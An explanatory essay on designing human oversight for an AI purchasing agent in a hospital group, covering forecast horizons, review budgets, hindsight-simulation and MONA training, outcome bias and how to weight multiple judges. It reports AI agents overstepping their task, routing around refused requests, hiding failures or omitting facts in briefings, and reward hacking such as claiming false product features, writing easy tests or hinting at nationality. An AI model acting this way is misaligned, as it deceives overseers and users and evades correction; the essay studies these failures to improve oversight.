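### Jaques's time-span of discretion

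In the 1950s, Elliott Jaques proposed an earlier way to match people to time horizons while advising Glacier Metal, a British manufacturer with recurring pay disputes. To compare the responsibility in very different jobs, he measured each job's "time-span of discretion", which is roughly the longest time a person works on their own judgement before a superior checks the result. A machinist whose parts are inspected every hour has a time-span of about an hour, while a buyer whose contracts are reviewed once a year has one of about a year.

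Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, assessed the method after using it in several industrial plants around San Francisco. They describe three findings that support it. Time-spans rise with rank. People whose jobs have similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay, even if they do different work in different industries. Irregular time-spans within an organisation tend to accompany conflict and dissatisfaction.

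Laner and colleagues also had doubts about Jaques's method. They call his assumption that discretion grows in proportion to the time without supervision a working hypothesis, since nobody can measure discretion directly. Time-spans are measured in hours and months, but an analyst still has to judge which task to measure. Existing methods of rating jobs were also more reliable than Jaques claimed, since an earlier study had found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between different companies' systems.

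A high time-span is no reason to trust an overseer's long-range forecasts, because none of this evidence concerns forecast accuracy. Managers give longer tasks to senior staff, so time-spans would rise with rank even if senior staff had no more foresight than anyone else. Jaques later extended the idea from jobs to people, holding that most adults can plan and carry out work up to about five years ahead and a few can go much further. But someone who can keep a five-year project going may still be unable to predict whether it will succeed.

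The measure is more useful when applied to the agent. For each permission, the hospitals can ask how long the agent could do the job badly before anyone noticed. For a saline order the answer is a few days, but for a three-year contract it could be years.

Laner and colleagues describe a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a special wrench and specifies its size, price range and perhaps the make. Each instruction limits the worker's discretion only if the foreman can check that the worker followed it. The same is true of instructions for an agent. If the hospitals tell their agent to prefer reliable suppliers but cannot check reliability, they have left the choice to the agent.

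### AI forecasters as distant judges

An AI forecaster is like a distant judge in most respects. It has no ties to the wards and works from public information and any briefing it receives, but it can answer far more questions than a person can.

On public questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. The forecasting site Metaculus compared the two on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance would produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the organisers of another comparison, reports a similar change.

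The choice of forecaster still matters. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An organisation that picks a bot without seeing its record may get one that forecasts much less accurately than those behind the headline result.

The contest did not test most of what the hospitals need to know. Its questions could be settled within months. The previous round, for instance, included a question on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. No current system is old enough for anyone to score its three-year forecasts. The contest also used public events, which a bot can research as well as a professional can, whereas the news does not report the stock on a ward's shelves. An overseer also needs two forecasts, one for accepting the plan and one for refusing it, but a contest can usually score forecasts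 only against what happened.

The hospitals could therefore reasonably use a bot with a good record for short-term questions about public events, such as the port strike. On the two-supplier plan, it could give another opinion on the national supply of a drug. But if the bot and the purchasing agent run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the bot's agreement would add little.

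### Sound steps that add up to a bad plan

A reviewer who judges only near-term consequences can approve every step of a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose the agent buys 40% of the hospitals' saline from the cheapest supplier and raises that share by one percentage point a week. Every order arrives on time, so the pharmacist has no reason to object. After 45 weeks the share is 85%, the other suppliers have lost interest in supplying the hospitals, and the hospitals depend on one company without anyone having decided that they should.

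Each order is fine on its own, so checking orders more carefully would not help. The hospitals need a limit on each supplier's total share, and someone to watch it. If head office must review any supplier whose share passes 60%, the review starts in week 21, while the other suppliers are still taking orders.

Software agents can cause the same problem by doing more than their users intended without breaking any rule. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Human approval may not prevent this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped its task.

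An agent can also reach a refused outcome in another way. After another interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on differently. If head office refuses an exclusive contract with a saline supplier, the agent might still move orders to that supplier one at a time. Overseers should therefore record both the action and the outcome they are refusing, which in this case is dependence on one supplier.

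### Judges who depend on the agent's account

The pharmacist can check the shelves, but the outside forecaster has only a briefing. If the agent writes that briefing, the forecast can only be as good as the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures and the agents' stated reasoning did not match what had driven their actions.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Mitchell and colleagues note that when several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs. A briefing for a human judge can likewise leave out information the judge needs.

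Suppose that 5% of plans like the two-supplier plan lead to a serious shortage. In one in ten of these plans, a supplier's factory has failed a safety inspection, and the risk of a shortage is 30%. The risk for the rest must be about 2.2%, since 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% is about 5%. The agent can't open the inspection report and doesn't mention this in the briefing. A forecaster who assumes that the agent read the report and found nothing wrong will estimate the risk at 2.2%. If the agent had mentioned that it couldn't open the report, the forecaster would have said 5% or asked for the report, which might have raised the estimate to 30%.

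The hospitals can require every briefing to list what the agent looked for and could not find. They should also give distant judges some information that does not pass through the agent, such as the suppliers' original documents and the pharmacy's own stock counts. A record of the agent's actions also helps, and 57.9% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions wanted a lasting one. This record should come from the systems the agent uses, not from the agent's own summary. Even when the pharmacist isn't the best forecaster, she can help by comparing the briefing with what she sees on the ward.

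### More reviews than people can do

A good assignment fails if the overseers have too little time to carry it out. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or focusing on borderline cases. Some liked to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may keep reviewers motivated but is a poor way to find serious errors. These were the participants' impressions, so the workshops do not show which approach catches the most errors.

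A hospital can choose which of an agent's orders to review by how much an error in each would cost. Suppose a pharmacist has two hours a day for reviews. At two minutes each, she can review 60 of the agent's 400 orders, and at $60 an hour, each review costs $2.

| Type of order | Orders a day | Chance of an error | Cost of an error | Expected loss per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 345 | 0.2% | $200 | $0.40 |
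| Unusual quantity or supplier | 45 | 4% | $1,500 | $60 |
| Drug with no substitute | 10 | 1% | $40,000 | $400 |

Reviewing a routine order costs more than even a perfect review would save. The pharmacist should check all 55 other orders and spend the remaining ten minutes on five routine orders chosen at random. Over 20 working days, she would review 100 routine orders. If the error rate had risen to 3%, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided she recognises every error she sees.

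Overseers need time set aside for long-range reviews. Someone will notice within a week if the pharmacist skips a delivery check, but perhaps not for two years if she skips her part of the two-supplier forecast, so the daily checks will tend to crowd out the forecast. Head office could reserve half a day each month for the agent's plans and the running totals, and take on only as many long-range reviews as fit in that time.

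## Showing overseers real or simulated outcomes before they judge

An organisation can shorten the forecast horizon by showing overseers real or simulated outcomes before they judge, instead of looking for a better forecaster. The hospitals could ask the pharmacist to rate the two-supplier plan after a year of deliveries, or after she has read a simulation of that year. Either would be a hindsight rating, made after the overseer has seen real or simulated consequences, rather than a foresight rating, made before anyone knows them.

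The difference matters most when developers train an AI on the ratings, because training builds overseers' repeated errors into the AI's behavior.

### How foresight ratings reward raised expectations

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model until its responses score well with the second. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

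1/(1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B))),

where R is the value of each response to the person and β measures how reliably they pick the more valuable one. Someone who chooses as soon as a conversation ends can only go by the value they expect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that such single-session ratings are cheap to collect but favour agreement and reassurance over longer-term outcomes.

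Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the AI's own words influence those expectations. Suppose the purchasing agent's two-supplier plan saves $2 million but carries a 12% risk of a shortage costing $25 million. The agent could honestly give the risk as 12%, or it could leave out a failed factory inspection and lead the overseer to put the risk at 2%.

| Description | Overseer's choice | Value the overseer expects | Average value in hindsight |
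|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Rosy | Accept | +$1.5 million | −$1 million |

Training on foresight ratings rewards the rosy description, and so unintentionally rewards omissions. If the agent is trained on hindsight ratings instead, the honest description is rewarded, because the chance of a shortage is 12% however the agent describes the plan.

### Hindsight simulation step by step

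Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They tested it on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing online courses. In the shopping version, it works as follows:

1. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see their features and the customer can't.
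2. The customer buys one of the three or nothing.
3. A separate language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares this experience with one at a second store and says which service was better.
5. The developers train the chatbot on many such preferences.

During training, a language model called Llama 3.1 70B simulated both the customer and the outcomes. The chatbots were much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each task used 10,000 training comparisons.

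Liang and colleagues measured success by "true utility". A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

When trained on immediate ratings, one of the chatbots earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. With immediate ratings, the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

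### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

A simulator makes mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these do less harm than a person's mistaken expectations if the simulator never sees the conversation, because the chatbot then can't improve its score by making the simulator more optimistic. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate base model. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

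The argument has a gap, because the advice still affects what the overseer chooses. In the two-supplier example, accepting the plan is worthwhile only if the risk is below 8%. If the simulator wrongly estimates the risk at 9%, accepting still scores worse than refusing, and the agent still does better by being honest. If it estimates the risk at 6%, accepting scores +$0.5 million, so the agent gains by using the rosy description to persuade the overseer to accept. An imperfect simulator helps as long as its errors don't change which choice looks best.

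### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants to see whether the results held for real people. Each participant shopped with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings, and rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

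| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

The study's results rest on only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies prepared in advance. Also, nobody can check a three-year supply plan in a few minutes, the way a shopper can check a television's resolution as soon as it arrives.

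The training ratings came from a language model, which may not judge as people do. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority shared the model's preference in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority in only 74% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

Seeing the outcome of one option can also leave an overseer unaware of a better one. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only one at $950, though another suitable model cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model and got the adjustable racks she wanted, so seeing the outcome gave her no reason to complain. The pharmacist needs to see simulations of both the two-supplier plan and keeping the present suppliers.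 If she saw only that the two-supplier plan worked, she could make the same mistake.

### What later steps reveal about an agent's actions

Unlike a chatbot that gives advice once, an agent takes many steps, and the value of each step may depend on what comes after it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated household where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The judges were AI models, not people, and answered with a choice or a probability.

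Researchers asked judges whether each of 2,849 actions in 167 agent runs had helped. At first, a judge saw only the run up to and including the action. The researchers then added the action's immediate result, followed by 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining run. For the judge they describe in most detail, seeing the immediate result moved actions an average of 1.95 places in the ranking of that run's actions. Seeing the whole run moved them an average of 3.30 places from their original position. Randomly reordering the 17 actions in an average run would move them by about 5.6 places, so the later steps changed the ranking considerably.

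A change in ranking may not be an improvement, but one run shows how it can be. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it in a microwave and put it back.

| What the judge saw | Score for putting the cold mug away | Score for opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| The run up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| The immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.18 |
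| The whole run | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Seeing the immediate result made the judgement worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet and the task looked nearly finished. A pharmacist who checks the two-supplier plan after a month could be misled in the same way, because the savings come immediately and a shortage may not come until the second year. Shortening the horizon helps only if the overseer is shown the consequence that matters.

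Liu and colleagues then trained a small model to do household tasks. When training rewarded only final success, the model completed 72.8% of the tasks. Adding scores from a judge changed the result, depending on what the judge saw and which question it answered:

| Question to the judge | Judge saw the run up to the action | Judge saw the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |
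| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |

Hindsight helped with the first question but did harm with the second. Once a judge has seen the whole run, the answer to whether the task succeeded is the same for every action, so useful and wasted steps receive similar scores. An overseer reviewing a finished plan should therefore say which steps helped or hurt, as well as how the plan turned out.

The best judge completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so recognising a useful step afterwards was evidently easier than choosing it beforehand. Likewise, a pharmacist who couldn't have designed a good supply plan might be able to say which parts of one worked. But no run lasted more than 30 actions, and nobody has repeated the experiments with human judges.

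### Replaying weeks of real events

Past records let overseers see real outcomes without waiting for them. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks in which agents work through several weeks of recorded news, market prices, company filings and social media posts. A simulated clock hides everything that happened after the simulated date. The records date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models tested, so the models shouldn't have been trained on the outcomes.

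In two tasks, agents could learn from the results of their earlier decisions. One was to warn of news before it moved the price on a prediction market, and the other was to pick out posts that would become popular. Jin and colleagues tried two forms of feedback with two models and three ways of scheduling the agents' work:

- A daily note of what an agent had decided and what followed raised the average score for popular posts in five of six combinations, but its effect on news warnings was mixed.
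- Running three agents side by side and accepting each day's decisions from the one with the best record so far raised the average score for popular posts in all six combinations, at about 1.6 times the cost. It didn't consistently help with news warnings.

Scores also varied widely between repeated runs, so some of these gains may be due to luck. The second method probably worked on popular posts because some agents got stuck early in a bad routine, such as checking only every 12 hours. A note about past results often failed to change the routine, but choosing another agent avoided it.

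The hospitals could build a similar replay from last year's orders, strikes and factory closures, and show overseers how often relying on two suppliers would have left a ward short. The recorded events in ReLiveGym unfold the same way whatever the agent does, and the hospitals' replay would have the same serious limitation. It couldn't show whether a supplier would have raised its prices once the hospitals depended on it, or whether the dropped suppliers would have found other customers. Human overseers may also remember what happened, so the replay should use another hospital group's records or hide the names and dates.

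### Approval that looks ahead instead of at outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do the opposite and keep outcomes out of the overseer's approval. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps. For example, a purchasing agent might first change how it reports stock levels and later run stocks down in a way the new reports don't show.

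Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come later:

value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces the last term:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The agent is trained on one step at a time, so it gains nothing at the first step from setting up a trick that will earn reward at the second. It can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

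Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs. In another setting, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

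The overseer's foresight limits what an agent trained with MONA can learn. The agent won't learn to propose a second warehouse if the pharmacist can't see why it would prevent shortages, and it will learn to seek exclusive contracts if she wrongly believes they are safe. Evidence on who forecasts best at each horizon therefore matters more under MONA than under hindsight ratings, where the overseer doesn't have to predict.

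Farquhar and colleagues found that an overseer's approval doesn't have to be perfect. In their third setting, an agent moves boxes on a grid and can cheat by blocking a camera. Random errors in the approval made single-step training less reliable. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without cheating, but the agent began to cheat when it planned too far ahead. Because the errors were random, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an overseer consistently errs in one direction.

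In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the grid setting with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment ran for about a million, so the low figure may reflect short training as much as poor approval.

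### Choosing between hindsight and foresight

Unlike MONA, hindsight ratings can prevent a misleading answer given in a single step, such as a chatbot's false claim about a television. But they can also bring back the tricks that MONA prevents. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints led the copy to more profitable decisions.

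Hindsight simulation has two weaknesses. The person or model making the choice sees the agent's words, even if the simulator never does. The outcome doesn't show how the agent achieved it. If a purchasing agent keeps every ward supplied by taking stock reserved for another hospital, a pharmacist who sees only full shelves will approve.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that foresight ratings, combined with other checks on single steps, will be safer for future systems more capable than people. They acknowledge that an agent trained this way won't discover good plans that its overseers can't understand. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. Neither team has compared the two methods on the same task.

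For now, hindsight ratings seem better suited to advice whose results the agent can't manipulate, such as which of two products meets a requirement, and foresight approval to plans in which the agent's early steps affect how people will later measure its success. The hospitals could use both for the two-supplier plan by showing overseers simulated deliveries and having them approve each stage based on what they can foresee.

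### Acts that can't be undone and outcomes that come too late

Overseers see real outcomes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. If the hospitals pay a supplier $300,000 in advance and the supplier goes bankrupt, a low rating may improve the agent's next decision but won't recover the money. Before an irreversible action, the overseer can see only simulated outcomes, and some decisions are too urgent to wait for a simulation.

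Outcomes that are years away cause a similar problem. By the time overseers could give a final rating to a three-year contract signed today, the developers would probably have replaced the agent. Early indicators can be available sooner, but they only predict the outcome.

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as they cover more of the future, but the proof relies on later consequences counting for less. If each month counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the months after the first N carry γ^N of the total weight of an endless future. A 12-month simulation leaves out 28% of the weight when γ = 0.9 and 89% when γ = 0.99. An organisation that cares almost as much about the third year as about the first can therefore take little reassurance from the proof.

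Errors in the simulator can also grow during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model proposed improvements to other models and a learned predictor estimated how well each proposal would work. At several points in training, the researchers carried out the proposals for 60 test cases and compared the real results with the predictions. A fixed predictor was at first about as reliable as one they kept updating, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. A simulator of hospital supplies would probably need similar updates as the agent found new kinds of plan, but the real outcomes needed to correct it would take three years to observe.

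### Marking down good decisions for bad luck

Even accurate outcomes can mislead an overseer through outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result reveals nothing about how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

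*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap was wider, at 1.81 for success and 0.45 for failure. It also appeared among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, so telling overseers to ignore luck probably won't be enough.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, made the test harder by giving the failed operation a 2% risk of death and the successful one an 8% risk. People still rated the decision to operate higher after success (1.66) than after failure (0.88), so they favored the riskier decision because it had worked.

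Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision maker knew something the judge doesn't, or may be deceiving the judge. Both can be true of an AI agent. Suppose an agent properly checks half of its plans, which fail 5% of the time, and skips the checks on the other half, which fail 20% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the agent skipped the checks rises from 50% to 80%. But if the overseer can see from the system's records that the agent made the checks, the failure was bad luck and she shouldn't lower her rating of the decision.

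The hospitals can reduce outcome bias by asking overseers for a foresight rating before showing them the outcome, and keeping it beside the hindsight rating. If the hindsight rating is much lower, the overseer should name the fact that changed her mind and say whether the agent could have known it at the time. A factory inspection that the agent never looked up would justify a lower rating, but an earthquake would not, because the agent couldn't have predicted it.

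Overseers should also see many simulated outcomes, not one. A single simulation of the two-supplier plan would show no shortage 88% of the time, so the pharmacist might approve the plan even though its 12% risk is above the 8% limit. In 1,000 simulations, she would see about 120 shortages, give or take 10, which is clearly more than the 80 the limit allows. More simulations reduce the effect of luck but not the simulator's bias, so if the simulator underestimates the risk by half, all 1,000 simulations will share that error.

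## Combining overseers who stand at different distances

Running a simulation many times can't remove an error that every run shares, and asking many people can't remove a mistake they all make. Combining judges helps only as far as they are wrong in different ways. A ward pharmacist and an outside forecaster often are, since they work from different facts, so the hospitals may do better by averaging their forecasts than by choosing between them. (Averaging suits judges who answer the same question. When each judge answers one part of a question, as with the two-supplier plan, the hospitals multiply the answers instead.)

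### The best weights for two judges

Suppose the pharmacist and the forecaster each predict the percentage of a supplier's orders that will arrive late. The hospitals give her prediction a weight of w and his 1 − w. The best w depends on her mean squared error e₁, his mean squared error e₂, and the mean product of their errors, c. If she is 3 points too high and he is 2 points too high, the product is 6. If he is instead 2 points too low, it is −6. So c is large when they tend to be wrong in the same direction and close to zero when their errors are unrelated.

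The mean squared error of the combined forecast is

w²e₁ + (1 − w)²e₂ + 2w(1 − w)c,

which is lowest when

w = (e₂ − c)/(e₁ + e₂ − 2c).

The table applies this to the invented pharmacist and forecaster whose ranking reversed between one month and three years. The errors are in squared percentage points, and the values of c are also invented.

| Horizon | Pharmacist's error | Forecaster's error | c | Pharmacist's best weight | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, plain average |
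|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 | 16 | 2 | 0.875 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Three years | 64 | 36 | 24 | 0.23 | 33.2 | 37 |

At one month, the forecaster adds little to the pharmacist's accuracy. At three years, the pharmacist is less accurate than the forecaster, but giving her judgment a weight of 0.23 lowers the error from 36 for the forecaster alone to 33.2. An equal average is worse than the better judge alone at both horizons, so an organisation that always weights its overseers equally can lose accuracy by adding another overseer.

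A less accurate judge deserves some weight whenever c is smaller than the better judge's mean squared error, which is 36 at three years. Suppose both judges relied on the same briefing from the purchasing agent, and this raised c from 24 to 34. The pharmacist's weight would fall to 0.06, and the combined error would be 35.9, barely below the 36 for the better judge alone.

The hospitals can measure only total errors, which include the part nobody could have avoided. That part adds the same amount to e₁, e₂ and c, so it cancels out of the weight. The formula also works for probabilities, with Brier scores in place of e₁ and e₂.

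### Removing known biases first

At three years, the pharmacist's forecasts are 4 points too high on average and the forecaster's 1 point too high. If the hospitals subtract these biases before combining the forecasts, the errors fall to 48 and 35. Subtracting the biases also removes the 4 × 1 they contributed to c, which falls to 20. The pharmacist's best weight rises to 0.35, and the combined error drops from 33.2 to 29.8. This improvement is nearly as large as the one from replacing the plain average with the best weights.

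The correction matters less when the biases are in opposite directions. If the forecaster's answers were 1 point too low, the original weights would leave a combined bias of only 0.15 points (0.23 × 4 − 0.77 × 1), so removing the two biases would make almost no difference.

Human ratings of AI agents also need to be adjusted for differences between reviewers, because a change in who is reviewing can look like a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 interviews that a voice-and-video agent had conducted and human reviewers had scored. Some interviews had more than one reviewer, which helps to distinguish a harsh reviewer from a bad interview. After adjusting for the reviewers, they found that the agent's rated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026.

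Zhang and Esposito also estimate that the agent changed enough in about five weeks to make an old evaluation a poor guide, though the figure is imprecise and reflects a few sudden changes. The biases and weights that the hospitals learn from an agent's early proposals may also stop applying once its developers update it.

### Why more judges from one place add little

If n judges each have a mean squared error of e, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the error of their plain average is

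e × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

As n grows, this approaches e × r, because the hospitals cannot reduce the error that the judges share by asking more of them. The table uses e = 64, the pharmacist's error at three years.

| Number of judges | Error correlation 0.6 | Error correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 17.9 |
| Unlimited | 38.4 | 12.8 |

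Averaging the estimates of ten pharmacists from the same hospital, whose errors are correlated at 0.6, gives a mean squared error of 41. Averaging the estimates of three people who are individually just as accurate, but whose errors are correlated at 0.2, gives 29.9. Two such people match an unlimited number of pharmacists from the one hospital. After the first few pharmacists, the hospitals would gain more by paying for one opinion from elsewhere than for another pharmacist's.

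Among financial analysts, sharing a location makes errors more alike. Cen, Chang and Dasgupta (2020), in *Do Analysts Learn from Each Other?*, examined forecasts of US companies' annual earnings from 1994 to 2010. They measured how geographically concentrated each company's analysts were by squaring the share of analysts in each city and adding the results. This index is 1 if all the analysts work in the same city, 0.625 if three work in New York and one in Chicago, and 0.375 if two work in New York, one in Chicago and one in Dallas.

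When the index was one standard deviation lower, which is slightly less than the difference between those two groups, Cen and colleagues' measure of how much of the analysts' uncertainty they all shared was about 10% lower. The average forecast was also more accurate, and its typical error of about 15 cents on a $50 share would be roughly 2 cents smaller. That gain halves when Cen and colleagues allow for how accurate the analysts' first forecasts of the year were, so part of it may come from other differences between companies.

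Local news seems to be one cause. When stories about risk or uncertainty in an analyst's state became more common, the analyst's next forecast tended to be less optimistic than other analysts' forecasts for the same company. Two analysts in the same state read the same stories and probably make the same adjustment. *The Value of Differing Points of View* (Gerken and Painter, 2023) used satellite images of shops' car parks to show that analysts build local conditions into their forecasts. Gerken and Painter also found causal evidence that average forecasts become less accurate when analysts are concentrated in one place.

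These results concern annual earnings and one kind of closeness, shared location. Nobody has measured how the correlation between overseers' errors changes when they judge consequences further in the future. It could rise if everyone relies on the same recent figures, which would make extra judges from the same place even less useful.

### Letting judges see each other's forecasts

A distant judge can learn from a close one. Bartram, Chhaochharia and colleagues, in *Learning from Local Analysts*, found that analysts forecast distant companies more accurately after observing the forecasts of better-informed local analysts. Cen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying what happened when analysts moved, entered the profession or left it. An analyst who hadn't moved made larger errors when these changes left their colleagues more concentrated in one place. The effect was stronger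 for analysts far from the company, who had more reason to rely on others.

People may also copy one another without learning anything. Cen and colleagues cite an estimate that 63% of analysts move toward the average forecast regardless of the information in it. An earlier study concluded instead that analysts exaggerate their differences.

If the outside forecaster sees the pharmacist's figure before giving his own, her information enters the average twice, once through her forecast and once through his. The hospitals should therefore collect the first forecasts separately and keep them. If they then let the judges exchange facts and revise, they need separate weights for the revised forecasts, because the exchange changes both the errors and c.

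### Information that every judge already has

A plain mean can give too much weight to shared information even when every judge reasons well and none copies another. Suppose ten pharmacists read the same head-office report, which puts a supplier's late rate at 20%. Each has also seen some deliveries on her own ward, and the late rates they observed average 10%. The report and each pharmacist's observations are equally reliable, so each pharmacist weights them equally, and the ten forecasts average 15%.

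The hospitals now have eleven equally reliable pieces of evidence, one report and ten sets of observations, whose average is (20 + 10 × 10)/11, or 10.9%. The plain mean of the forecasts gave the report half the weight, because all ten pharmacists had used it, but the correct weight was one eleventh. If each piece of evidence has a mean squared error of 4 and the errors are independent, the mean squared error is 1.1 for the plain mean and 0.36 for the average of all eleven pieces. Asking more pharmacists can't bring the plain mean's mean squared error below 1, because half of the report's error stays in every forecast.

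Cen and colleagues point out this flaw in the average of analysts' forecasts, yet investors follow that average more than any other combination. The hospitals could avoid the flaw by asking each pharmacist what she would expect based on her own ward alone, then adding the report once.

Judges also share the base rate, so the plain mean of their forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose 10% of suppliers fail an audit, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each of two judges has evidence that doubles the odds to 2 to 9, so each gives a probability of 18%. That is the right answer if they saw the same evidence, but if their evidence is independent, the odds double twice, to 4 to 9, and the right answer is 31%. The hospitals have to know what evidence each judge had, because the forecasts are the same in both cases.

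### Combining forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues compared the plain average of forecasts with the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator in their long-range study of nuclear weapons and borders. The aggregator is based on the assumption that forecasters hold different pieces of information. It starts from the base rate and uses how far the forecasts depart from it to estimate how information is spread among the forecasters. The resulting forecast can be more extreme than the average.

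For each group size, they drew 500 random groups of forecasters, combined each group's answers and averaged the scores. With enough forecasters, both methods beat the typical individual and the base rate, on both subjects and at every horizon. Each added forecaster helped less than the last. Combining forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years.

The aggregator was more accurate than the plain average at 5 and 10 years, but slightly less accurate at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters can use specialised knowledge over 5 or 10 years, so their forecasts contain different information worth combining. Over 25 years, the forecasts may differ mostly because of noise, which a plain average removes efficiently.

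That reading fits the growth of noise in analysts' earnings forecasts, but another result of the same study is harder to reconcile with it. Specialists on nuclear weapons were still clearly more accurate than generalists in forecasts 25 years ahead, so at least some of the differences between forecasters still came from knowledge.

The evidence is also thin, because it comes from the same few forecasters, hurried answers and coarse scale as the study's other results. Unlike the plain average, the aggregator had base rates calculated from the actual outcomes. This makes its lead at 5 and 10 years less impressive and the average's edge at 25 years a little more interesting.

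An organisation shouldn't choose its method on this result alone. Even if the pattern is real, a three-year supply plan is shorter than the shortest horizon in the study, so the result gives the hospitals no reason to prefer a plain average when judging such a plan.

### When equal weights do better than estimated ones

To find the best weight, the hospitals need the true values of e₁, e₂ and c, but they have to estimate these from past cases. Missing the best weight by d adds (e₁ + e₂ − 2c) × d² to the combined error. At three years, equal weights miss it by 0.27, which adds 52 × 0.27², or 3.8. Estimated weights do better than equal weights only if they typically miss by less than 0.27.

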